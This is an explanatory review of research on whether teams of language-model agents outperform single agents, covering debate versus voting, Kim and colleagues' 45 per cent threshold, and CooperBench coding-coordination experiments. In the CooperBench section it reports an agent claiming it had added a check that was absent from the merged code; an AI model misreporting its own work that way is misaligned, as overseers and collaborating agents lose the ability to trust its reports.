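| 30 per cent of tokens replaced at random | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 70 per cent of tokens replaced at random | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 70 per cent of words masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
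| 70 per cent of words deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team's accuracy hardly changed, and the team overtook the single agent when random tokens or masks replaced 70 per cent of the text. This may be because each worker writes a short result for the next, so damage in one step does not carry over directly.

Few agents work with text that is 70 per cent nonsense. A long history full of search results is more like the condition in the last row, where the single agent stayed ahead. The experiment confirms that a team can outperform a single agent whose context is bad enough, but it doesn't show that context gets that bad in ordinary long tasks.

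Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, despite its title. They wrote 588 test problems about investors who buy and sell shares. Each problem includes a month of prices for many companies. The model must work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, and who did so first or last. GPT-5 scored 57.0 per cent when it received each whole problem five times and its most common answer counted.

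Jwalapuram and colleagues then designed a team for these problems. One model call identifies the investors and their targets. For each investor, another call extracts the relevant prices and passes them to a calculator agent without the rest of the tables. An ordinary program coordinates the calls and compares the resulting dates. With this design, GPT-5 scored 96.5 per cent at about the same cost. The open model GPT-OSS-120B improved from 26.1 to 36.1 per cent, while the older GPT-4o still made too many retrieval and calculation errors to benefit.

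This is good evidence that dividing a task can improve results far more than the extra tokens would explain, since the team used hardly any more tokens. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of separate contexts in particular, because the program made the final comparison for the team, while GPT-5 alone had to make it itself. People who knew the task had also fixed the order of the steps, so by Anthropic's distinction this is a workflow rather than a team of agents that plan for themselves.

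Systems that design their own teams did much worse on the same problems. The best improved GPT-5 by 6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost. Jwalapuram and colleagues also tried six such systems on other tests, including a version of BrowseComp. The systems generally did worse than the vote over five answers and cost up to ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where they helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

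### Debate against a simple vote

A useful baseline for any team of agents is to have one model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. This uses extra computation without any communication. A debate among peer agents adds rounds of communication and usually ends in a vote as well.

Debate became popular in 2023, after Du and colleagues showed that it could beat a single answer. By 2024, Huang and colleagues had found that debate did not beat a vote over the same number of answers on school mathematics, according to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026).

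*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation on seven sets of questions. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.8 per cent after two rounds of debate, compared with 72.1 for a single copy. But a vote over five initial answers, without debate, reached 76.9 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0 for a single copy, 69.3 for debate and 72.4 for the vote. More rounds of debate lowered the averages.

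Qwen's result depends heavily on one test, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate 76. Without that test, the averages are nearly equal, at 73.2 for the vote and 73.4 for the debate. For Llama, the vote still leads the debate by about 2.5 points.

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each agent has a weight for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's weight each time another agent gives it. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. It then sees five answers from agents with the same beliefs. On average three are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the agent's chance of giving the right answer is still 60 per cent. A particular debate can raise or lower that chance, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call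 such a process a martingale.

When agents are right more often than not, a majority vote can be more accurate than a single agent. If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. Debate can weaken this effect, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. If they all copy one agent, the vote is no more accurate than that agent's answer.

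The model leaves out the main reason to hold a debate, which is that a good argument might persuade more agents than a bad one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents state their confidence, weigh answers by it, and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that training agents to criticise answers well can have the same effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theory of Choi and colleagues alongside a rival one by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. In theory, then, debate may or may not improve on the initial vote, depending on whether agents recognise good arguments.

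*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that debates among small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, were no more accurate than agents reviewing their own answers alone, though they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The debating models adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) also tested small models, and its debates did change more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three sets of questions, but a vote among nine independent answers did equally well.

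Other results favour debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), the task was to infer product attributes that a listing does not state. With ten calls to GPT-4o each, debate scored 87.9 per cent and voting 86.7. Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, using Llama 3.1 70B. A single answer scored 64.3 per cent, voting 68.7 and debate 70.0. Mixture-of-agents scored highest, at 71.4. In this method, several copies of the model answer, the next layer of copies reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and a last copy combines them. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so mixture-of-agents' lead of 2.7 points over voting could be chance, though similar settings showed the same pattern.

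On the same test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. Debate scored 56.7 per cent using 19,571 tokens, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1 per cent using 13,982.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measure cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts every token that a model reads or writes, while Wunderlich and colleagues estimate processing time. Debaters have to read a lot, and models read much faster than they write. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read only the previous round's answers, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

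*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With five agents, three rounds and *r* = 0.5, the 15 calls of the debate cost as much as 35 independent answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate and voting wrote almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. A debate can therefore look cheap or expensive depending on whether one counts the tokens written, all tokens or the time.

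Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine studies, including those of Tran and Kiela, Choi and colleagues, and Wunderlich and colleagues, as well as part of Kim and colleagues' 260-configuration study. In studies that reported both a single answer and a vote, the team beat the single answer in 123 comparisons but failed to beat the vote in 53 of them. Against votes and other opponents with matched budgets, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to question the value of teams, and one supplied more than a third of the configurations, so the average is weak evidence about teams in general. The 53 comparisons where the team beat the single answer but not the vote are more informative, because only the opponent changed.

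These studies mostly ask questions with short answers, such as multiple-choice questions, which agents can settle by voting. Voting is harder to use for a program or a research report, because there may be no most common version among ten attempts. Someone then has to read them and choose, or another agent has to combine them, in which case the agents are already working as a team.

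## On which tasks does a team beat a single agent?

Most work people give to agents, unlike these short questions, involves searching, running programs and changing files. On such tasks, a team's success rate can be nearly double a single agent's, or less than half of it.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is the broadest comparison. It tested nine models on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the first two versions of the preprint covered 180 configurations and the third covered 260.

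### The experiment and its results

A configuration is one model, organised in one way, on one set of tasks. Kim and colleagues used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Each model worked as a single agent, as three independent agents, as three subagents under an orchestrator, as three debating peers, and as a hybrid team. The prompts and tools stayed the same. The six benchmarks were:

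- Finance Agent: questions for a junior financial analyst, which typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes.
- Workbench: office jobs such as sending emails and updating calendars, with 16 tools.
- BrowseComp-Plus: questions whose answers are spread over several websites.
- SWE-bench Verified: real bug reports, for which the agent must write a fix that passes the project's tests.
- Terminal-Bench: jobs on a command line, from configuring a network to training a model.
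- PlanCraft: making an item in the game Minecraft from the materials at hand.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the models. The last column shows the relative change from the single agent for the worst and best teams.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 | 34.9 | 63.1 (orchestrator) | +57% to +80.8% |
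| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 31.8 | 34.7 (peers) | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | 100 | 62.9 | 66.4 (peers) | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | 100 | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −70% to −39% |

A team beats a single agent by a large margin only on Finance Agent, where using an orchestrator brings a gain of 28 percentage points. All three model families improved there, but the paper's figures are inconsistent, because the family averages under an orchestrator (63.6, 74.0 and 79 per cent) are all higher than the overall average of 63.1 per cent.

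Some of the other differences are tiny. The best team on Terminal-Bench completed 63 of 180 runs, and the single agent completed 62. (These averages include Gemini 3 Flash as a ninth model, although the text counts only eight on the two benchmarks with 20 tasks, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7.)

Averaged over all teams and benchmarks, the change was −0.3 per cent. The average is close to zero because gains on Finance Agent cancel out losses elsewhere, and without that benchmark it would be about −15 per cent. Kim and colleagues print a 95 per cent confidence interval of −58.7 to +77.2 per cent next to the average, but an interval this wide must describe the spread of the individual results.

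### Independent parts and chains of steps

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft with examples from the agents' transcripts. In one Finance Agent task, a single agent researching a merger searched the news, then company filings, and used its remaining turns to follow one lead after another without covering enough of the topic. Under an orchestrator, one agent looked at news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. None needed the others' results to begin, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

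In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the item. In the team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up a recipe takes no time, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. The messages between the agents also used up part of the budget.

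The explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues picked the examples after seeing the results and did not measure how well each task divides. They gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and reported that teams stop helping above about 0.40. But Finance Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419, so the score can't separate the biggest success from the biggest failure. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on the benchmark.

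*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, provides some independent support. It tested models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 when it worked alone. Its score rose on two kinds of task that divide easily, from 16.1 to 40.4 on questions about collections of more than 24 documents and from 7.0 to 19.1 on web searches that fill in a large table.

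Haiku scored lower as an orchestrator (34.3) than alone (40.1) on downloading a batch of files, even though that task should also divide easily. The comparison also favors teams, because Haiku could choose subagents that ran on other models and the budgets were not equal.

A team can sometimes suit a task even when its steps must be done in order. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites earlier work that completed a million-step task without an error by giving each step to a fresh agent. The paper weighs the reliability a single agent loses as its history grows against what a team loses whenever one agent hands over to another.

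Suppose, for example, that an agent gets each of its first ten steps right 99 per cent of the time, and each of the next ten 95 per cent of the time. It then completes a 20-step task with probability

0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.54.

If two agents do ten steps each, both stay in the reliable range, and the team succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰ × *h* ≈ 0.82*h*, where *h* is the chance that the handover goes well. The team is more likely to succeed than a single agent if *h* is above 0.66. With a stronger model that still gets 98 per cent of the later steps right, *h* has to exceed 0.90. Splitting a ten-step task can only lower the chance of success, because one agent would stay in the reliable range throughout and a handover adds a way to fail.

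PlanCraft tasks are too short for a single agent's performance to decline as its history grows, so there is nothing to gain from a handover. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on five benchmarks with models of three sizes. Teams helped when the benefit of a shorter context outweighed the information lost in handovers. Stronger models gained less from the shorter context and lost more from the missing information.

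### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known result is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. It comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 configurations. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*z*,

where *z* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at *z* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which the paper converts to about 45 per cent. It is unclear how, because the single-agent scores in the table already average about 46 per cent and the threshold should lie above the average.

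The threshold is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If we assume a standard deviation of 20 points, that range would be about 40 to 59 per cent.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, corrected for the fact that results on the same benchmark are related. But that p-value belongs to a different term in their formula, which shows only that teams tend to do well where single agents do well. The term that makes the benefit shrink (−0.236) has a p-value of 0.105 after the same correction, which is not statistically significant. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling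 principle".

They also report that the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94 per cent) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. This is not an independent test, because the formula behind the threshold was fitted to data that include these two benchmarks. Yang and Shi (2026) also point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that each case used only 20 tasks and compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams had scored highest.

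Comparing the best of four teams with one single agent favours the teams. If all five systems had a true success rate of 25 per cent and their runs were independent, the best team would still beat the single agent by about 10 points on average through luck alone.

The published scores allow a stricter test of the rule, using only the orchestrated team. The team scored lower in all seven cases where the single agent scored at least 45 per cent. In the nine cases where the single agent scored below 45 per cent, the team scored higher in five, the same in two and lower in two. So the rule was much better at predicting when the team would do worse than when it would do better.

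Even the seven losses may owe something to chance. Suppose that both systems really succeed half the time. If the single agent gets lucky and scores 60 per cent, the team will usually seem worse, and if the single agent scores 40, the team will usually seem better. A graph of the team's gain against the single agent's score then slopes downwards although the team makes no difference. Yang and Shi prove that the measured slope approaches

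λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. If β is zero and λ is 0.8, the measured slope is −0.2. With 20 tasks per score, λ can be well below 1.

### What the formula can predict

The full formula has 20 parameters. It predicts success from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as overhead and duplicated work. In cross-validation, which tests a formula on results left out of the fitting, it explains about 37 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.373).

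A much simpler formula, with only capability, tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Adding the coordination measures raises this to 0.363, adding the single agent's score lowers it to 0.358, and adding combinations of the factors brings it to 0.373. The total improvement of 0.013 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.170 across the parts of the data used for testing.

This is partly because the coordination measures contain little information beyond which of the five structures was used. Kim and colleagues calculated one value of each measure per structure and applied it to every model and benchmark. An orchestrated team, for instance, has an overhead of 285 per cent whether it is researching a merger or building a wall.

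The formula also gives little support to the paper's warning about growing errors. The error amplification factor estimated from transcripts, 17.2 for independent agents, had no significant effect on success on its own (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues report that failed tasks increased by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, and by their average success rates, peers failed slightly less often than single agents. A related effect, which combines the error estimate with the single agent's score, remained significant under the stricter statistics.

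The advice about tools is contradictory. Kim and colleagues write that the inefficiency of teams does the most harm on tasks with many tools, though this effect is also not significant after the correction for related results (p = 0.205). But in a worked example, they recommend a team of peers for a task with 16 tools on which a single agent succeeds 63 per cent of the time. This goes against both their warning and the 45 per cent threshold. The example has the same values as Workbench, where peers scored highest. Part of the case against teams on tool-heavy tasks is the hybrid team's Workbench score, which the paper gives as 21 per cent in one place and elsewhere as only 1.2 per cent below the single agent's, or about 62 per cent.

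Despite its weak fit, the formula identified the best structure for 87 per cent of the configurations held out from fitting, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice and 54 per cent for a formula based on capability alone. This requires only ranking the structures correctly, and errors that affect all structures equally, such as misjudging how hard a benchmark is, do not change the ranking. For example, if the formula predicts 50 per cent for a single agent and 55 for peers, and the true scores are 30 and 35, both predictions are 20 points too high but peers still rank first.

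However, the 87 per cent applies to familiar benchmarks and models. Kim and colleagues tried the formula on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, using BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56 per cent, but the hybrid scored between 39 and 44 per cent and was not the best for any of them.

### Were the budgets equal?

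Kim and colleagues describe the equal budget in two ways. In one passage, they say they matched the maximum number of iterations, giving the single agent more rounds to make up for working alone. In another, they say they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt.

The settings in the paper's appendix don't fit the first description. A single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while three peers could take up to 27. Three subagents, with 3 iterations each in up to 5 rounds, could take up to 45, not counting the orchestrator's own.

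The second description conflicts with the efficiency figures. Single agents succeeded on 46.6 per cent of tasks and orchestrated teams on 46.3 per cent, so if they had used the same number of tokens, their successes per token would have been about equal. The paper reports 3.1 times as many successes per token for the single agent, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens.

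The overheads of 58 to 515 per cent also point to unequal budgets. They match the extra turns that each team took compared with the single agent's 7.2:

| Structure | Turns | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% |
| Peers | 26.1 | 263% |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% |

Kim and colleagues describe this overhead in some places as messages between agents and in others as extra tokens. It can't be only messages, because independent agents exchange none and still have an overhead of 58 per cent.

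If the teams had more computation, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence that teams do worse on that task, but their 28-point gain on Finance Agent is harder to interpret. A single agent limited to ten iterations may have run out of iterations before it finished searching, and these results don't show how much of the gain a single agent with 30 or 40 iterations would have matched.

Adding more agents brings diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and concluded that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team grows beyond three or four. But in their test of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that performance peaked and then fell as teams grew. Over three runs of 89 tasks with GPT-5 mini, a single agent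 solved 38 tasks at least once, a medium-sized team solved 47 and a large team solved 39.

### Does the threshold hold for newer models?

The three newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus fit the threshold fairly well, though here too the comparison is with the best of four teams. GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 per cent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 per cent.

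Yang and Shi ran a stricter, preregistered test. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and must follow the company's written policy. The models included GPT-5 nano and mini, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, and two small Qwen3.5 models. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser answered policy questions. For each company, every system attempted 50 tasks three times each.

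Of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's technical checks, the team did worse in 12, by between 11 and 81 points, and tied in one. The threshold correctly predicted a loss in all ten cases where the single agent was clearly above 45 per cent. In the two cases clearly below it, the rule predicted a gain, but the team lost 13 and 22 points:

| Telephone company tasks | Single agent | Team | Team's gain with no token limit |
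|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 19.3% | −10.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 12.0% | +0.7 points |

The team was limited to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed in a fairly long conversation, and attempts that ran out account for 74 per cent of the team's average loss. Without a limit, the Gemini team performed as well as the single agent, but used 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

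The team was also badly designed. Its orchestrator did not have the definitions of the database agent's tools, so 13 per cent of its orders to change a record named a tool that did not exist. Overall, the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's change orders exactly as written. When Yang and Shi gave the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly as written, but they did not repeat the full experiment. Their result therefore shows that a team does not always improve on a weak single agent, but it does not show that every team would fail at customer service.

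In Gao and colleagues' tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold correctly predicted whether Haiku would score higher or lower as an orchestrator than alone on five of the eight kinds of task. One exception was writing reviews of research papers, where Haiku scored 65.4 alone, far above the threshold, and 78.2 as an orchestrator. Some of these scores are quality ratings rather than success rates, so they are only a rough test of the threshold.

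*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for the newest models. In its experiments, agents built whole programs from scratch on 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. The main agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents. With GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents raised the share of hidden tests that the programs passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. A smaller set of runs with Claude Opus 5.5 showed similar patterns.

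On ProgramBench, one of the two benchmarks, most of the gain from using subagents came on hard tasks, and the gain shrank as models improved. In a task called atlas, the agent has to rebuild a tool for managing databases. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 per cent of the tests alone and 77 per cent with subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent alone, and subagents added only 2 points. This fits the idea that stronger agents need less help, but it can't confirm the figure of 45 per cent, because the share of tests passed for one program is a different measure from the share of all tasks completed.

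ProgramBench gives agents a working copy of the program they have to rebuild. Lyu and colleagues also found that subagents had helped because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop before it had thoroughly compared its own version with that copy. When they told the single agent to try the copy's commands and options first and check its own version against them, its score on atlas rose from 47 to 75 per cent. That recovered nearly all of the team's 30-point gain at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer and checked more without being told.

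Together, the newer results support only half of the rule. A team rarely helps much when a single agent already does the task well, but a poor single-agent score is not enough reason to expect a team to do better.

### Task properties that predict a gain

The most useful property of a task is that its parts can start at the same time because none needs another's results. Merger research, questions about many documents and the list of company directors have this property, but PlanCraft does not. The evidence still comes mostly from comparing a few benchmarks after the fact, and the batch downloads in SwarmBench are an exception.

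Task size also matters, because dividing a small task saves little. A team helps more when the material would fill a single agent's context window, or when the agent gets worse as it goes on. Lyu and colleagues saw such a decline in runs of up to 20 hours, where a single agent kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement. Handing the existing code to a new session with an empty history sped up early progress in every comparison. This gives one of the benefits of a subagent without running several agents.

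The parts of a divided task also have to fit together. In the same long runs, the team wrote more files and shorter functions than the single agent. This helped it on a program that displays differences between files, where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file and the team finished clearly ahead even at equal cost. When the single agent had divided its code sensibly, the team's lead was small or the single agent won.

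The messages that agents must send each other should be short and easy to predict. Yang and Shi's team did not meet this condition because its orchestrator had to give precise instructions for tools it could not see.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives three conditions, any one of which may be enough for communication between agents to raise accuracy: the agents have different information, an outside check accepts correct changes more readily than wrong ones, or different models make different mistakes. Software tests provide such a check, but a single agent can run the same tests, as one did on atlas, so it makes sense to try a single agent with tests first.

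When a single agent scores low on a task, it is worth finding out why before adding more agents. If the agent ran out of context or stopped too early, a team may help, but a fresh session or a better instruction may help at lower cost. If the model lacks a skill the task requires, adding more copies of the same model won't supply it.

Testing this on one's own work requires more tasks than many of these studies used. When both systems succeed about half the time, the difference between their scores on 20 tasks each has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Distinguishing a 10-point gain from chance with reasonable confidence takes about 200 tasks per system, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same ones.

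## What goes wrong when agents share work?

When agents divide a task, the result can fail even if each agent does its own part well, because the parts don't fit together. In the June 2025 essay for Cognition, Yan gives the example of copying the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent has to build a moving background with green pipes, but it misreads its instructions and builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another has to build a bird that the player can move up and down, but its bird moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

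Yan drew two principles from such cases. The first is to share context, which means giving each agent the full record of what the other agents have seen and done, not just a short message with its subtask. Copying the user's request to both subagents isn't enough, because the request may be spread over a long conversation, and the main agent may have learned important details from its own tool calls.

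The second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. Suppose both subagents have the full record and understand the game correctly. Nobody has specified a drawing style, so each agent picks one as it works, and the bird still clashes with the background. Sharing context at the start can't prevent this, because neither agent has chosen a style yet. Yan therefore recommended a single agent as the default.

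Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition now ran teams of agents that worked in practice, mostly by letting only one agent write code. Other agents could review that code or advise the writer. Groups of agents that write in parallel were still rarely used.

Cognition doesn't apply this rule strictly. Its agent Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large feature among child agents, which report back to it. Yan writes that managers at first gave overly detailed instructions about code they knew little about. Agents also assumed that their child agents could see everything they saw, and child agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others. The essay doesn't compare the success rates of these teams with a single agent's, so it is mainly useful as a description of one company's experience.

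### Two agents and one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) measures the problem with 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code and must each add a different feature. Software engineers on the research team wrote the features and checked that the code could contain all of them at once. But the features affect the same parts of the code, and in 77 per cent of tasks the reference solutions conflict.

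Each agent is told only about its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's next prompt. When both have finished, Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, merges the two sets of changes. If both agents have changed the same lines in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict. A small model then tries to resolve trivial conflicts, such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

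For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts of completed tasks.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the GPT-5 and Claude pairs succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as a single agent. The drop calculated from the counts is slightly smaller, at 42 per cent for GPT-5 and 45 per cent for Claude.

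A single agent has nothing to merge, but people can divide these tasks successfully. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents. The coding was not too hard for the agents either. Pairs running the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could implement its own feature alone.

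On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds a feature that also has to work. If features succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6 per cent for two would imply 57 per cent for three and 47 per cent for four. The actual rates were 10 and 17 points lower.

The benchmark consists of small features chosen to overlap (the average one changes 52 lines), so it measures how well agents handle collisions, not how often they collide in ordinary work.

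### Communication, commitment and expectation

Letting agents message each other made almost no difference to how many tasks they completed. GPT-5 pairs completed 27.9 per cent of tasks with or without messages, and Claude pairs completed 25.9 per cent with them and 27.3 per cent without. This is surprising, because messaging took up to a fifth of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts.

In one task from Jinja, a library for generating web pages, both agents had to add an option to the same function, which groups items in a list. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same group, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, mostly about which of them would edit which lines, but didn't agree on what the code should do. The second agent included both options in its version but reported the wrong default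 for the capitalization option, and the first agent didn't notice.

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed attempts and traced each failure to one of three causes.

Communication failures (26 per cent) occur when agents don't exchange the information they need. In one case, an agent described a conflict and asked which approach its partner preferred. The partner never answered, and both kept working from assumptions that might not match.

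Commitment failures (32 per cent) occur when an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The second agent had relied on the report and could not verify it by looking at the first agent's copy of the code.

Expectation failures, in which an agent has the information but doesn't take it into account, were the most common, at 42 per cent. In one case, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said exactly where the related code would go. The first agent then worked as if that code would not exist, and the merge failed.

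In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu recalled expecting models that could "speak English" to coordinate more closely. Instead, their fluency often hid failures to coordinate. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. The partner sent a detailed reply saying it would add the whole section, including the first agent's part.

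Successful pairs tended to make more specific agreements. Pairs that shared a plan in the first message had merge conflicts in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the others. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should also exchange things a partner can check, such as the exact first line of a function, instead of saying that the function is ready.

### A newer model, with shared code

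Human developers can usually look at each other's code. A May 2026 report on the CooperBench website describes experiments in which agents could too. The experiments used Codex with the newer model GPT-5.5.

The web page lists no author, but its smaller experiments also appear in *docs* (ProKil, 2026), a contribution to the project's code. ProKil's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives the name Hao Zhu, one of the original paper's two first authors. The report is therefore a follow-up by the benchmark's own team. Zhu prepared the contribution with Claude Code's help.

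In one arrangement, two equal agents shared a Git repository and could fetch each other's changes from it. In another, a lead and a member each implemented a feature, sharing a task list and a folder for notes and code. The lead then combined the two features.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with a shared repository | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
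| Lead and member | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The structured team was the most accurate and the slowest. The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about as long again bringing in the member's code and rerunning the tests. The two agents' median times add up to 6 minutes 35 seconds, or 1.7 times the single agent's time. The real ratio may be higher, because the single agent ran on busier machines. The report contains no token counts, so it doesn't show whether a single agent with the same budget would have done as well.

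The differences in accuracy are also small. Each has a standard error of just under 3 points, if we ignore that the arrangements shared the same tasks. On a subset of 50 tasks, the pair with a shared repository beat the single agent 28 to 24 in Zhu's first published results, but lost 25 to 27 in the later report. The structured team's advantage is probably real, but it's unclear whether two equal agents did worse than one.

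Zhu also ran an ablation on the same 50 tasks, removing parts of the structured team's setup one at a time.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Without the shared folder | 15 of 46 | 33% |
| Without the task list | 20 of 48 | 42% |
| Without a tool for waiting for messages | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Without automatic updates of the task list | 30 of 50 | 60% |
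| Without formal requests and replies | 35 of 50 | 70% |

Only the folder and the task list made a large difference. The member also used the folder to give its code to the lead, so the difference probably came more from sharing code than from sharing notes. Two agents that could only exchange messages completed 13 of the 50 tasks, fewer than in any other arrangement. Zhu ran each setup once, which isn't enough to conclude that formal requests and replies did harm.

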